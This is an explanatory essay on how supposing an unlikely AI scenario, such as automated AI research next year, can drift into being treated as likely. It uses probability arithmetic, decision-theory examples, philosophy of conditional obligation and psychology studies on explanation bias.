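# How a Worst-Case Assumption Becomes the Expected Case in AI Strategy, and How to Prevent It

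## Supposing a scenario and believing it

Scenario analysis means describing a possible future in some detail and working out what an organisation should do if it happens. Armies and emergency services have long used it, and so do people who work on AI strategy, the study of what governments, companies and researchers should do about increasingly capable AI systems. These analysts often choose a scenario they think is unlikely because it would do great harm or leave little time to react. This can be sensible, but the assumption can get lost as the advice is passed on, and people may then think the advice is meant for the most likely future.

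A *supposition* is a claim that someone treats as true during an analysis, whether or not they believe it. A *tail scenario* is a possible future that the analyst gives a low probability, usually one with large consequences. The name comes from the thin ends of a probability curve. The *worst case* is the most harmful scenario an analyst considers, though more harmful ones may be possible. The *expected case* is the future people plan for by default because they think it is likely.

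### A memo that begins with "assume"

Imagine that an adviser at a science ministry writes a memo whose first line is "Assume AI can automate AI research by the end of next year." Call that supposition S. The adviser does not think S likely and gives it a probability of 10%. The memo then traces what would follow. One consequence, X, is that a government takes control of a leading AI company within three years. Inside the assumption, the adviser puts X at 80%. If S turns out to be false, the adviser would put X at only 5%. (These numbers are for illustration and imply no view about the real ones.)

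The 80% is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(X|S). Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, treat supposing as a provisional change of belief: a person temporarily takes the supposition as true and adjusts their other opinions to fit. The usual rule for the adjustment is

P(X|S) = P(X and S) / P(S)

To calculate the probability of X given S, we set aside every possibility in which S is false and find the share of the remaining probability in which X is true. Because this means dividing by P(S), the result doesn't show how likely S is. The adviser could think S has a probability of 1% or 90% and still write 80% in the memo for X given S.

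To get the overall probability of X, the adviser has to bring the discarded possibilities back in:

P(X) = P(S) × P(X|S) + P(not S) × P(X|not S)
= (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.05)
= 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125

So the adviser believes X has a 12.5% chance overall. A reader who forgets the premise will think the adviser's estimate is 80%, more than six times as high. With these numbers, 80% would be the right overall figure only if S were certain. Even a reader who gave S a 50% chance should arrive at 42.5%.

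The word "assume" is also ambiguous, as Eva and his co-authors illustrate with the Kennedy assassination. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that somebody else did. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case, we work out what else we would believe on learning that the claim was true. In the second, we work out how things would be if something had made the claim true while changing as little else as possible. An adviser who learned that S was true would also conclude that AI progress had been faster than it looked, and perhaps that companies had kept results secret. An adviser who imagined adding automated research to an otherwise unchanged world would conclude neither. The formula above fits the first kind of supposing, and a memo that switches between the two will contain inconsistent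 figures.

The memo ends with advice to stop funding five-year doctorates and spend the money on emergency staff. This is a *conditional recommendation*, advice of the form "if S is true, do A". An *unconditional recommendation* is advice to do A now, given everything that might be true. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a puzzle that shows why an unconditional recommendation is not just a conditional one with the "if" clause removed.

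Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody knows which, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners live if they block the right one and drown if they block the wrong one. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and exactly one miner drowns. With even odds, the rescuers should block neither, because that saves nine miners for certain, while blocking a shaft saves five on average. This is so even though "if the miners are in A, block A" and "if they are in B, block B" both seem right. Blocking A gives the better average only when the chance that the miners are in A exceeds 90%.

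Philosophers disagree about how to square these judgements with logic. Kolodny and MacFarlane give up the general rule that "if S, then A" together with S yields A. Others say that "ought" has two senses, one relative to all the facts and one relative to what the agent knows. A planner doesn't need to resolve this, because on either view, a complete set of good conditional recommendations, one for every possible future, does not determine what to do before anyone knows which future is coming. Cutting "if S" from the adviser's last page therefore produces a new claim, and the memo contains no argument for it.

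### How the premise goes missing

*Drift* is the unannounced change from supposing a scenario to treating it as likely, with no new evidence for it. In the case of the memo it would run like this:

1. The adviser states the premise: AI can automate AI research by the end of next year.
2. The adviser works out consequences inside the premise, including the 80% chance of a government takeover.
3. The adviser draws advice from those consequences: cut the doctorates, hire emergency staff.
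4. Someone repeats the advice, or the 80%, without the premise.
5. Someone takes the premise itself as likely.

Nothing has gone wrong in the first three steps. The last two can happen in the author, in an editor's summary or in a reader. After months of working inside S, the author may plan the next project around it without asking again how likely it is. An editor writing a summary may cut the opening line because it contains no finding. A reader who has the full text may skim to the recommendations and reason that a ministry would hardly propose to stop funding doctorates unless it thought S probable. That inference is understandable, because advice usually reflects something of what the adviser believes, and the reader has to notice that a memo written on a supposition is an exception. Drift can therefore occur even when every sentence in the document is correct and the author has never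 changed their mind.

### Three meanings of "expected"

The phrase "expected case" adds to the confusion because it can refer to at least three things. Imagine a forecaster who gives automated AI research a 30% chance of arriving in two years, 25% in four years, 20% in eight, 15% in fifteen and 10% in forty. The *mode*, the most likely value, is two years. The *median*, the point by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is four years. The *mean*, the average weighted by probability, is about nine and a half years, though it would not be finite if the forecaster also allowed some chance that automated AI research never arrives. Mathematicians use "expected value" for the mean, but in ordinary speech "what we expect" is closer to the mode, and forecasters often report the median.

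Real forecasts of AI *timelines*, estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of capability or effect on the world, have this lopsided shape. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario kept its title because 2027 was still his mode, or most likely year, after his median had moved to 2028. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces a newer Kokotajlo forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode is 2028, its median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2028. So someone who plans for it to arrive by the end of the most likely year is planning for something Kokotajlo thinks probably won't happen.

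The mode can also change with the length of the periods being compared, even if the forecast stays the same. When Ord groups the same forecast by US presidential term instead of by year, the peak moves from the current term, which gets 28%, to the next, which gets 35%. A headline giving either peak would convey little of this, and Ord thinks that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years". Part of what looks like a tail scenario becoming the expected case may therefore just be readers mistaking an author's mode for a date by which the event will probably have happened.

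### Accepting a claim without believing it

A person can plan on a claim without believing it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that the attitudes guiding our plans include not only belief but also *acceptance*, which is roughly taking a claim for granted in a particular context. One of his examples, which Paglieri quotes at length in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, concerns someone planning a construction project. Each subcontractor can give only a range of likely costs. The planner, unsure whether there is enough money to do the whole project at once, takes it for granted that every bill will come in at the top of its range and checks whether the money would cover the total. If offered a bet on the actual total, the same person would reason differently. The planner makes this worst-case assumption knowingly, because running out of money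 halfway through is a worse mistake than being too careful.

L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In his definitions, which Alston quotes in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one attends to the matter. To accept it is to have a policy of including it among one's premises, "whether or not one feels it to be true". People can decide to adopt a policy but not to have a feeling. Acceptance can also vary with the setting, which matters more to Bratman than to Cohen. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the example of a lawyer who thinks a client is guilty and accepts the client's innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with friends.

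Both Bratman and Alston distinguish acceptance from mere supposition. For Alston, one can adopt a working hypothesis for a limited purpose without taking a stand on whether it is true, whereas to accept a claim is to regard it as true. Acceptance could therefore be a middle stage in the drift from supposition to belief. The adviser supposes S for one memo, the ministry then adopts S as a standing assumption in its budgets, and eventually the staff believe it. Alston remarks that acceptance can turn into belief as people go deeper into a religion they have accepted, but he has no data on this, and his remark is about religious life, so it is at most a hint about what happens in ministries.

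By contrast, Soter holds that accepting something against one's beliefs takes continuing effort, because a person has to notice and block the old belief wherever it would steer their reasoning. When distracted, they slip back to what they believe. The adviser would slip back to 10%, the reverse of drift. If she is right, an author with a settled estimate of S has some protection, and a reader who never formed an estimate is most at risk because they have nothing to slip back to.

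Paglieri denies that acceptance in Bratman's sense is a basic attitude alongside belief, though he defends a different notion of acceptance, based on the acceptance of conditional statements. In his view, the planner in the construction example believes that top-of-range costs are unlikely but possible, and badly wants to avoid financial trouble, and this belief and desire explain the behaviour. He finds it clearer to describe the planner as unwilling to take the risk than as accepting that the costs will be high. An adviser doesn't need to settle the dispute, but Paglieri's wording is better for a memo because it keeps the low probability in the sentence.

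The bet in Bratman's example also suggests a way to detect drift. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, their *credence*. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson describes an old interpretation on which someone who would pay 80 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.8 in rain. This definition has serious problems (a monk indifferent to everything may have credences but no interest in bets), but Jackson allows that betting might still be a useful, imperfect guide. An adviser has drifted if they would pay 10 cents for a dollar bet on S before writing the memo and 40 cents afterwards, having learned nothing new about S in between.

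### Revision, precaution and neglect

The condition about learning nothing new is essential, because people should raise the probability of a scenario when the evidence favours it. Suppose the adviser finds a result that is four times as likely to appear if S is true as if S is false. The odds on S rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%, and the overall probability of X rises from 12.5% to about 28%. That is a large change, but anyone can check it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows its working in this way. One input to its model of when AI will automate coding is how much AI assistance speeds up coding today. It reports Kokotajlo's median estimate, a factor of two, alongside the evidence he weighed, which ranges from a study by the evaluation group METR (a factor of 1.04 to 1.2) to an internal Anthropic survey (an average of 4). Readers who disagree with the estimate can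 therefore see what to dispute.

Deliberately preparing for an unlikely disaster isn't drift either. Cryptographers designing a way to communicate privately assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that survives total eavesdropping will also work when nobody is listening. As Buck Shlegeris points out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 essay on making AI systems do what their designers intend, they don't think this is usually so. The essay ends with two questions from the researcher Mary Phuong: when should you believe that things will go badly, and when should you focus your efforts on the worlds where they do? Drift happens when people mistake an answer to the second question, perhaps their own, for an answer to the first.

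The opposite error is to ignore the unlikely scenario. Ord's example is a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption a credible outcome. A minister who dismisses S because it is unlikely, and reads only the part of the analysis in which S is false, will put the chance of a government takeover at 5%, less than half of the correct 12.5%. S contributes 8 of those 12.5 percentage points, nearly two thirds of the total risk. Preparing for S is sound when the harm avoided, weighted by its probability, outweighs the cost of preparing. *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008), a paper on the ethics of future technologies, makes a related case against excluding speculative scenarios from ethical debate, because that would rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

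## When advice for an unlikely case is good advice overall

Preparing for an unlikely scenario brings a benefit if the scenario comes true and usually a cost if it doesn't. The standard way to weigh the two is to calculate the *expected value* of an action, its average value weighted by probability:

EV(A) = P(s₁) × V(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × V(A, s₂) + ...

V(A, s₁) is the value of doing A if scenario s₁ comes true. The scenarios have to cover every possibility, and no two of them can be true together.

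In the science ministry example, S again means that AI can automate AI research by the end of next year. The ministry has three ways to spend its budget. A crash programme would put everything into emergency preparation for S. Steady institution-building would continue training researchers and regulators. A mixed plan would keep most of the training and add a small emergency team. The values below are invented, and each measures how much better or worse the outcome would be than if the ministry did nothing.

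| Option | If S is true | If S is false | Expected value at P(S) = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | +100 | −20 | −8 |
| Steady institution-building | +10 | +15 | 14.5 |
| Mixed plan | +60 | +11 | 15.9 |

The crash programme's total is (0.10 × 100) + (0.90 × −20) = 10 − 18 = −8. It is easily the best option if S is true, but with a 10% chance of S, the ministry would do better to do nothing.

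If p is the probability of S, the three totals are 120p − 20 for the crash programme, 15 − 5p for steady institution-building and 11 + 49p for the mixed plan. Steady institution-building therefore has the highest total when p is below about 7%, the mixed plan when p is between about 7% and 44%, and the crash programme only when p is above about 44%.

An analyst who assumes S is in effect setting p to 1. The totals are then 100, 10 and 60, so the crash programme scores highest. This does no harm as long as the advice stays conditional on S. But if the condition is dropped and the ministry launches the crash programme while the real chance of S is still 10%, it gets −8 when it could have had 15.9. An official who has come to feel that S is only about as likely as not will also choose the crash programme, with the same result.

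Treating S as impossible is also a mistake, and whether it is worse than assuming S depends on how likely S is. At a 10% chance of S, it is the smaller mistake, because steady institution-building falls only 1.4 short of the mixed plan. At 40%, ignoring S falls 17.6 short, while assuming S falls only 2.6 short.

### The break-even probability

*Leverage* is how much good an action does if a given scenario comes true, regardless of how likely the scenario is. Each term of the formula multiplies leverage by that likelihood. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI timelines, and notes that a large difference in likelihood can outweigh a difference in leverage.

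Comparing two options takes only two differences. Let G be the gain, meaning how much better A does than the alternative if S is true. Let C be the cost, meaning how much worse A does if S is false. Then A is the better choice when P(S) × G is greater than (1 − P(S)) × C, which rearranges to

P(S) > C / (G + C)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. The mixed plan beats steady institution-building by 50 if S is true and trails it by 4 if S is false, so it breaks even when the probability of S is 4/54, or 7.4%. The crash programme beats the mixed plan by 40 if S is true and trails it by 31 if S is false, so it breaks even at 31/71, or 43.7%.

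The formula shows when "if S, do A" supports "do A". One case is when A does little harm if S is false. Suppose that compiling a list of emergency contacts is worth 50 if S is true and wastes 0.1 if it isn't. The break-even probability is 0.2%, so the ministry should compile the list even if it thinks S very unlikely. Another case is when the choice makes no difference unless S is true. C is then zero, and any probability above zero is enough. Whoever writes an airliner's checklist for landing on water can assume that the aircraft is coming down on water, however rarely that happens, because nobody will follow the checklist otherwise. In all other cases, someone has to make and defend a claim about how likely S is.

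The answer also depends on what the crash programme is compared with. Compared with doing nothing, it breaks even when S is 20/120, or about 17%. An advocate who put S at 20% could correctly show that the programme was better than nothing, but it would still be the worst of the three options, with 4 points against 14 for steady institution-building and 20.8 for the mixed plan.

The action may also change the chance of S. A crash programme, for example, might speed up the research it was meant to prepare for. The ministry would then need a separate probability of S for each option. It would also have to count the harm S would cause, which the table leaves out because it measures only improvements over doing nothing.

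### A plan that is best in neither scenario

In the table, the crash programme is best if S is true, and steady institution-building is best if S is false. The mixed plan is still the right choice when S has a 10% chance of being true.

The rescuers of the ten trapped miners are in a similar position, since the option that saves nine for certain is the best one in neither case. Kolodny and MacFarlane, who took the example from Derek Parfit, turn it into a formal paradox:

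1. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
3. The miners are in shaft A or shaft B.
4. So either we ought to block shaft A or we ought to block shaft B.

The premises look true and the steps look valid, but the conclusion is wrong, because the rescuers ought to block neither.

A shorter argument has an even stranger conclusion. If the miners were in shaft A, we ought to block it. We ought not to block it. So the miners aren't in A. But rescuers can't find out where the miners are by working out what they themselves ought to do. An official would make the same mistake if they concluded that S must be false because the ministry ought not to run a crash programme.

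One response is that "ought" refers to whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. On this view, the rescuers ought to block the shaft the miners are in, and it is false that they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this kind of "ought" doesn't help people decide what to do. They imagine a driver coming to a blind crossing on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best in light of all the facts, but it is still wrong. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. The driver needs to know *how much* worse a collision is, which a list of the best action in each scenario leaves out.

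Another response is that "ought" depends on what the person acting knows. The first two premises are then false as they stand, and only "if we *know* the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this view can't make sense of advice. Someone who knows where the miners are can tell the rescuers "No, you ought to block shaft A", and the adviser and the rescuers really disagree, even though the rescuers judged correctly given what they knew.

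Their own solution keeps the premises and gives up *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer A from S and "if S, then A". In their account, "if" temporarily adds the supposition to our information, and we judge what we ought to do by that larger body of information. Once we drop the supposition, the advice may no longer hold. They consider the rule safe when we already know that S is true, or when the conclusion doesn't depend on what anyone knows. For example, if the miners would have a jackhammer in shaft A and a blowtorch in shaft B, and they are in one of the two shafts, then they have one or the other. A planner can likewise combine factual consequences across scenarios, but can't combine advice in the same way.

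Few philosophers have followed them in rejecting modus ponens, according to *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2025). Égré, Rossi and Sprenger keep the rule and give up reasoning by cases. They hold that we can accept that the miners are in A or B without accepting that they are in A or accepting that they are in B, so a conclusion that follows from each separately needn't follow from "A or B". Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, also keeps modus ponens. He argues that adding a premise changes the information against which we judge "ought", so "we ought not to block A" can stop being true once we assume that the miners are in A. Charlow (2011), in *What we know and what to do*, agrees that modus ponens fails but thinks this is irrelevant to the puzzle, which he takes to be about when our information allows us to treat a good outcome as a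 reason for acting. The dispute continues, with Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, defending the rejection of modus ponens with a more conventional theory of meaning.

Von Fintel's *The best we can (expect to) get?* (2012) has the most useful reply for someone drafting a memo. He thinks the two conditionals either use "ought" in the all-the-facts sense or are short for "if we *learn* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". Given what the rescuers know, he says, we ought to block neither shaft even if the miners are in A, because their being there doesn't mean we know it. He also imagines observers judging the rescuers. A team that guessed and blocked the right shaft would have saved everyone, but the observers wouldn't recommend that team for the next disaster.

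On von Fintel's second reading, "if S, run a crash programme" becomes "if we learn that S is true, run a crash programme". That is an instruction to watch for evidence of S and keep the option open. He adds that if the rescuers had an hour and might find the miners in that time, they ought to look first. If the ministry could find out for certain whether S was true before committing the money, it would choose the crash programme in the 10% of cases where it was and steady institution-building in the rest. Its expected value would be (0.10 × 100) + (0.90 × 15) = 23.5, which is 7.6 more than the mixed plan offers. The ministry should therefore wait and investigate if doing so would reduce expected value by less than 7.6. Real evidence would be less conclusive, so it would be worth less than this.

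A related puzzle arises from describing an action too favourably. Schlenker (2026), in *Defusing Watkins’ Paradox for the semantics of deontic modals*, discusses a game with 100 buttons, one of which wins €10. A turn costs €1, and the player doesn't know which button wins. It seems that the player ought to press the winning button, which seems to imply that the player ought to press a button. But a turn loses 90 cents on average. Schlenker argues that the example doesn't refute the standard theory of "ought". In planning, the equivalent of "press the winning button" is a recommendation such as "fund the safety technique that will work", which nobody can act on without already knowing which technique that is.

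### Long chains of premises

So far S has been a single assumption, but a scenario often needs several things to go a certain way. Suppose S requires five steps, and the adviser gives each an 80% chance on condition that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The whole chain has only a 33% chance of holding, even though every step looks safe, so the ministry should choose the mixed plan. An official who remembers only the 80% given to the last step will choose the crash programme.

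The 33% is the probability of the whole chain. A conclusion drawn from the chain may be more likely than that, because it could also come true in another way. In the adviser's original memo, for example, a government takeover of an AI company had a 5% chance even if S was false.

Multiplying probabilities can also give an answer that is far too low. The election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At 50% each, his chance of passing all six was less than 2%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that these odds gave Trump a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) once he had passed the first four stages, but prediction markets then had him at 74%. The entry accepts that a low initial figure may have been reasonable, but rejects the assumption that Trump would still face even odds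 at each remaining stage after passing the first four. A candidate who gets that far is probably stronger than he first appeared.

The rule is to multiply conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a 2016 reply by Jeff Kaufman, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the failure to do this first among the causes of the error. The rule matters a good deal for AI scenarios because their steps often have a common cause. If the first of the adviser's five steps happened because AI progress was faster than expected, the other four become more likely too. If the first step has a probability of 80% and each later step has a conditional probability of 95%, the probability of all five happening is about 65%.

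Splitting a scenario into steps can also make the estimate too low. If an event has an 80% chance and an analyst splits it into five steps, each step needs a probability of about 96% for the total to stay at 80%. Many people hesitate to write down a number that high. If they put 80% for each step because it sounds modest, their estimate for the event falls to 33%. The estimate will also be too low if some of the steps aren't necessary.

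None of this makes the multiplication wrong, and Arbital calls the fallacy only "purported". The opposite trick works just as well. Someone who lists five independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 20% chance gets a 67% chance that at least one leads there. Adding routes raises the total just as adding steps lowers it, so the length of the list needs as much scrutiny as the numbers on it.

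### When nobody can estimate the probability

An adviser may have no sound basis for putting any number on S. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. One rule for *Knightian uncertainty* is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that governments may need this rule when they lack important information and the worst case would be a disaster.

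Maximin is easy to confuse with assuming S and choosing the best option on that assumption. In the ministry's table, the worst outcomes are −20 for the crash programme, 10 for steady institution-building and 11 for the mixed plan, so maximin selects the mixed plan. It rules out the crash programme because that option's worst outcome occurs when S is *false*.

But the result depends on what the numbers measure. Suppose S would do 200 points of harm if the ministry did nothing, and the table recorded total outcomes, including that harm. The three options would then score −100, −190 and −140 under S, and maximin would select the crash programme even if S had a one-in-a-million chance. Expected value ranks the options the same either way, because the 200 points are subtracted from every option under S. Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, also keeps the same ranking, because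 it compares each option with the best one available in the same scenario. Anyone who uses maximin to justify planning for the worst therefore has to explain why outcomes should be measured one way rather than the other.

The case for the rule is strongest under three conditions, which Sunstein (2024) takes from the philosopher John Rawls in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The decision-maker can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face close to intolerable outcomes under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would give up the chance of the extra $50. Gardiner adds that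 the threat must be credible, since otherwise people could use the rule to justify precautions against anything they could imagine.

One objection is that these conditions make the rule trivial, since people should obviously remove a danger of catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein agrees that real cases are seldom like this. Removing every worst case connected with AI would mean losing large gains in health, safety and income. He points out that the examples earlier writers offered as good cases for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

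Many economists object that maximin makes sense only for someone with unlimited fear of risk. Someone following the rule would reject a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, and would choose instead an option that was certain to turn out almost as badly. Sunstein replies that the objection assigns probabilities in a situation where, by definition, none are available. He concedes that it has force when people at least know that the chance of disaster lies within a low range.

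Milton Friedman denied that there are situations in which probabilities can't be assigned, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that doesn't mean the dogs have good evidence about traffic. An official's hunch about AI may be no better founded. This reply shows that a probability can be worthless, but not that maximin is the best replacement for it. Sunstein says only that formal work on the question has not ruled maximin out.

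He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would give up by guarding against it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Under maximin, one would choose the first. That is sensible if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but timid if the difference hardly matters. The comparison requires a rough idea of how large the gains and losses are, but not how probable they are.

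Sunstein also thinks complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often put upper and lower bounds on the probability of a catastrophe, and the thresholds in the payoff table show when those bounds are enough to choose a plan. If the adviser can say only that the probability of S is between 10% and 40%, the mixed plan is best across the whole range. If the range is 1% to 5%, the ministry should stay with steady institution-building. It needs a further rule only when the range crosses a threshold, as 2% to 30% does. Even with that range, it can rule out the crash programme, because the mixed plan does better at every probability within it.

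## Experiments in which people assume or explain an outcome

The break-even calculations treat the probability of S as fixed while the adviser works on the memo. But spending weeks explaining how S would come about might make S seem more likely. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this on a small scale by asking people to imagine or explain an event they know is hypothetical, and then asking how likely it is. People who have imagined or explained the event usually rate it as more likely than people who haven't, a result known as the *explanation effect* or explanation bias.

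### The basic result

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz first demonstrated the effect in 1977. As Hirt and Markman (1995) describe the experiment in *Multiple Explanation*, participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then wrote down why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Afterward, they thought the patient was more likely to do it, even though they knew the event was hypothetical and the case history had not changed.

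In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined, before the 1976 US presidential election, that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ. In both experiments, asking some students to explain the event they had imagined made no further difference.

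The effect can outlast the experiment. Craig Anderson gave people made-up data about firefighters and asked them to explain why a taste for risk would make someone better, or worse, at the job. In the 1982 version, he then told them that the data were fictional (summarised in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, Litchfield and Fan, 2007). People who had explained a relationship still tended to believe it was stronger than people who had explained nothing did. In 1983 Anderson found that people were still more confident in theories of this kind a week after explaining them.

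Imagining an outcome can change behaviour as well as belief. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested, and the participants came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners who were about to be offered cable television. Some heard about its benefits, while others imagined themselves enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. Because these homeowners were spending their own money, the result makes it harder to argue that participants in such studies only say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. But imagining the service may have made them want it more, so the result doesn't show that they misjudged a probability.

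### Why explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these experiments and attributed the effect to how people approach the task. Asking people to explain an outcome draws their attention to a single possibility, the *focal hypothesis*. To explain it, they temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. While they hold that assumption, it changes how they represent the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for.

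The adviser at the science ministry could go through all three. The question "When, if ever, will AI automate AI research?" becomes "How does it happen by the end of next year?" A report that AI agents can finish a day's programming unaided then looks like an early stage of the story. The adviser looks for ways around the remaining obstacles rather than for obstacles missing from the story. S ends up fitting the evidence well, and the adviser becomes more confident in it.

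The mistake is failing to check how well the evidence also fits "not S". Suppose the report about programming was 80% likely to appear if S is true, and also 80% likely to appear if automated research takes another ten years. The odds on S should then stay at 1:9. Evidence that fits a hypothesis makes it more probable only if it fits the alternatives less well, and someone who is already assuming the hypothesis has no reason to check the alternatives.

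Koehler concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis after any task that requires them to treat it as if it were true. If so, reading a memo that begins with "assume" would make people more confident in the assumption, even if the prose is dry.

The older explanation relies on the *availability heuristic*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples or reasons come to mind. Someone who has just explained a Carter victory can easily recall several reasons for it, but few for a Ford victory. Carroll favoured this explanation because imagining the event was enough to produce the effect. But people who imagine an event also treat it as true for a moment, so Koehler's account predicts the same result.

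The two accounts are easier to tell apart when the outcome is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine catching a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given vague or internal ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the obscure ones made them think it less likely. Schwarz (2023) describes a similar pattern in memory. People who try to recall many things they do that increase a risk find it difficult, and they judge their risk to be lower than people who recall only a few do.

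Koehler's claim that assuming a hypothesis is "sufficient" to raise confidence therefore looks too strong, although the rest of his account can accommodate these results. A person who assumes that something is true and then can't make sense of it has learned that it fits badly. So a scenario exercise could produce the opposite of drift. If the adviser can't work out how S could happen, S may seem less likely than before, even though the adviser may only have failed to imagine a way.

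Experiments with ordinary quiz questions give Koehler some support. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, proposed that people choosing between two answers pick the more familiar one, tentatively assume it is true and explain why, while giving the other little attention. In two experiments, they asked people to judge each answer as though it were the only one on offer, which should make them explain both. People became less overconfident. Other researchers have argued that no such bias exists, and that trick questions and random error in people's reports are enough to explain the overconfidence that psychologists observe.

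### Explaining a second outcome

If explaining one outcome creates the bias, explaining another might remove it. Hirt and Markman tested this in three studies and tried to find out why it works. People who explain two outcomes might split the difference between them, or they might become confused and choose the middle of the scale. Hirt and Markman expected instead that people would realise the event is less predictable than they had thought, and start to consider outcomes that nobody had asked them to explain.

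In the first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the records contained no evidence that risk-taking helped or hurt. The students then rated the relationship between risk-taking and success from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship. The average rating was 8.2 among students who had explained nothing, 10.1 among those who had explained a positive relationship, and 5.9 among those who had explained a negative one.

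Students who explained two different relationships gave average ratings between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they explained and in whichever order. None of these averages differed reliably from that of the students who had explained nothing. Ratings were no lower after explaining "negative" and "none" than after explaining "positive" and "none", so the students weren't simply averaging the two relationships. They were as confident as everyone else and their ratings stayed above the midpoint, so they weren't confused either. When they gave their reasons, they were just as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had.

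The second study tested the role of memory by having 548 students forecast a football game between two invented high schools, Norwood and Medway. As expected, students who explained a convincing win for one team leaned towards that team. But students who explained two wins by the same team, one narrow and one convincing, made forecasts that were no more biased than those of students who had explained nothing.

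The students' recall was still lopsided. The researchers counted the facts each student recalled that favoured one team or the other. The share favouring Medway was 62% among students who had explained nothing, 71% among those who had explained only a convincing Medway win, and 69% among those who had explained both kinds of Medway win. Explaining a second outcome had therefore corrected the students' forecasts but barely changed the balance of what they recalled. This is evidence against the simplest version of the availability account, in which people base their forecasts on whatever facts come to mind most easily. Hirt and Markman prefer a related idea, that people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it.

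The third study used a real event, the 1993 race for baseball's National League East title. In May and June of that year, 115 people who knew baseball well read about the division's seven teams. Most of them explained why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some then did the same for another team. Everyone then estimated the Expos' chance of winning the division and rated their confidence in their predictions about the Expos.

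| Teams explained | Chance given to the Expos | Confidence (out of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 8.1 |
| Expos only | 69% | 9.5 |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% | 7.8 |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% | 8.0 |
| Expos, then a team of the participant's choice | 45% | 7.5 |
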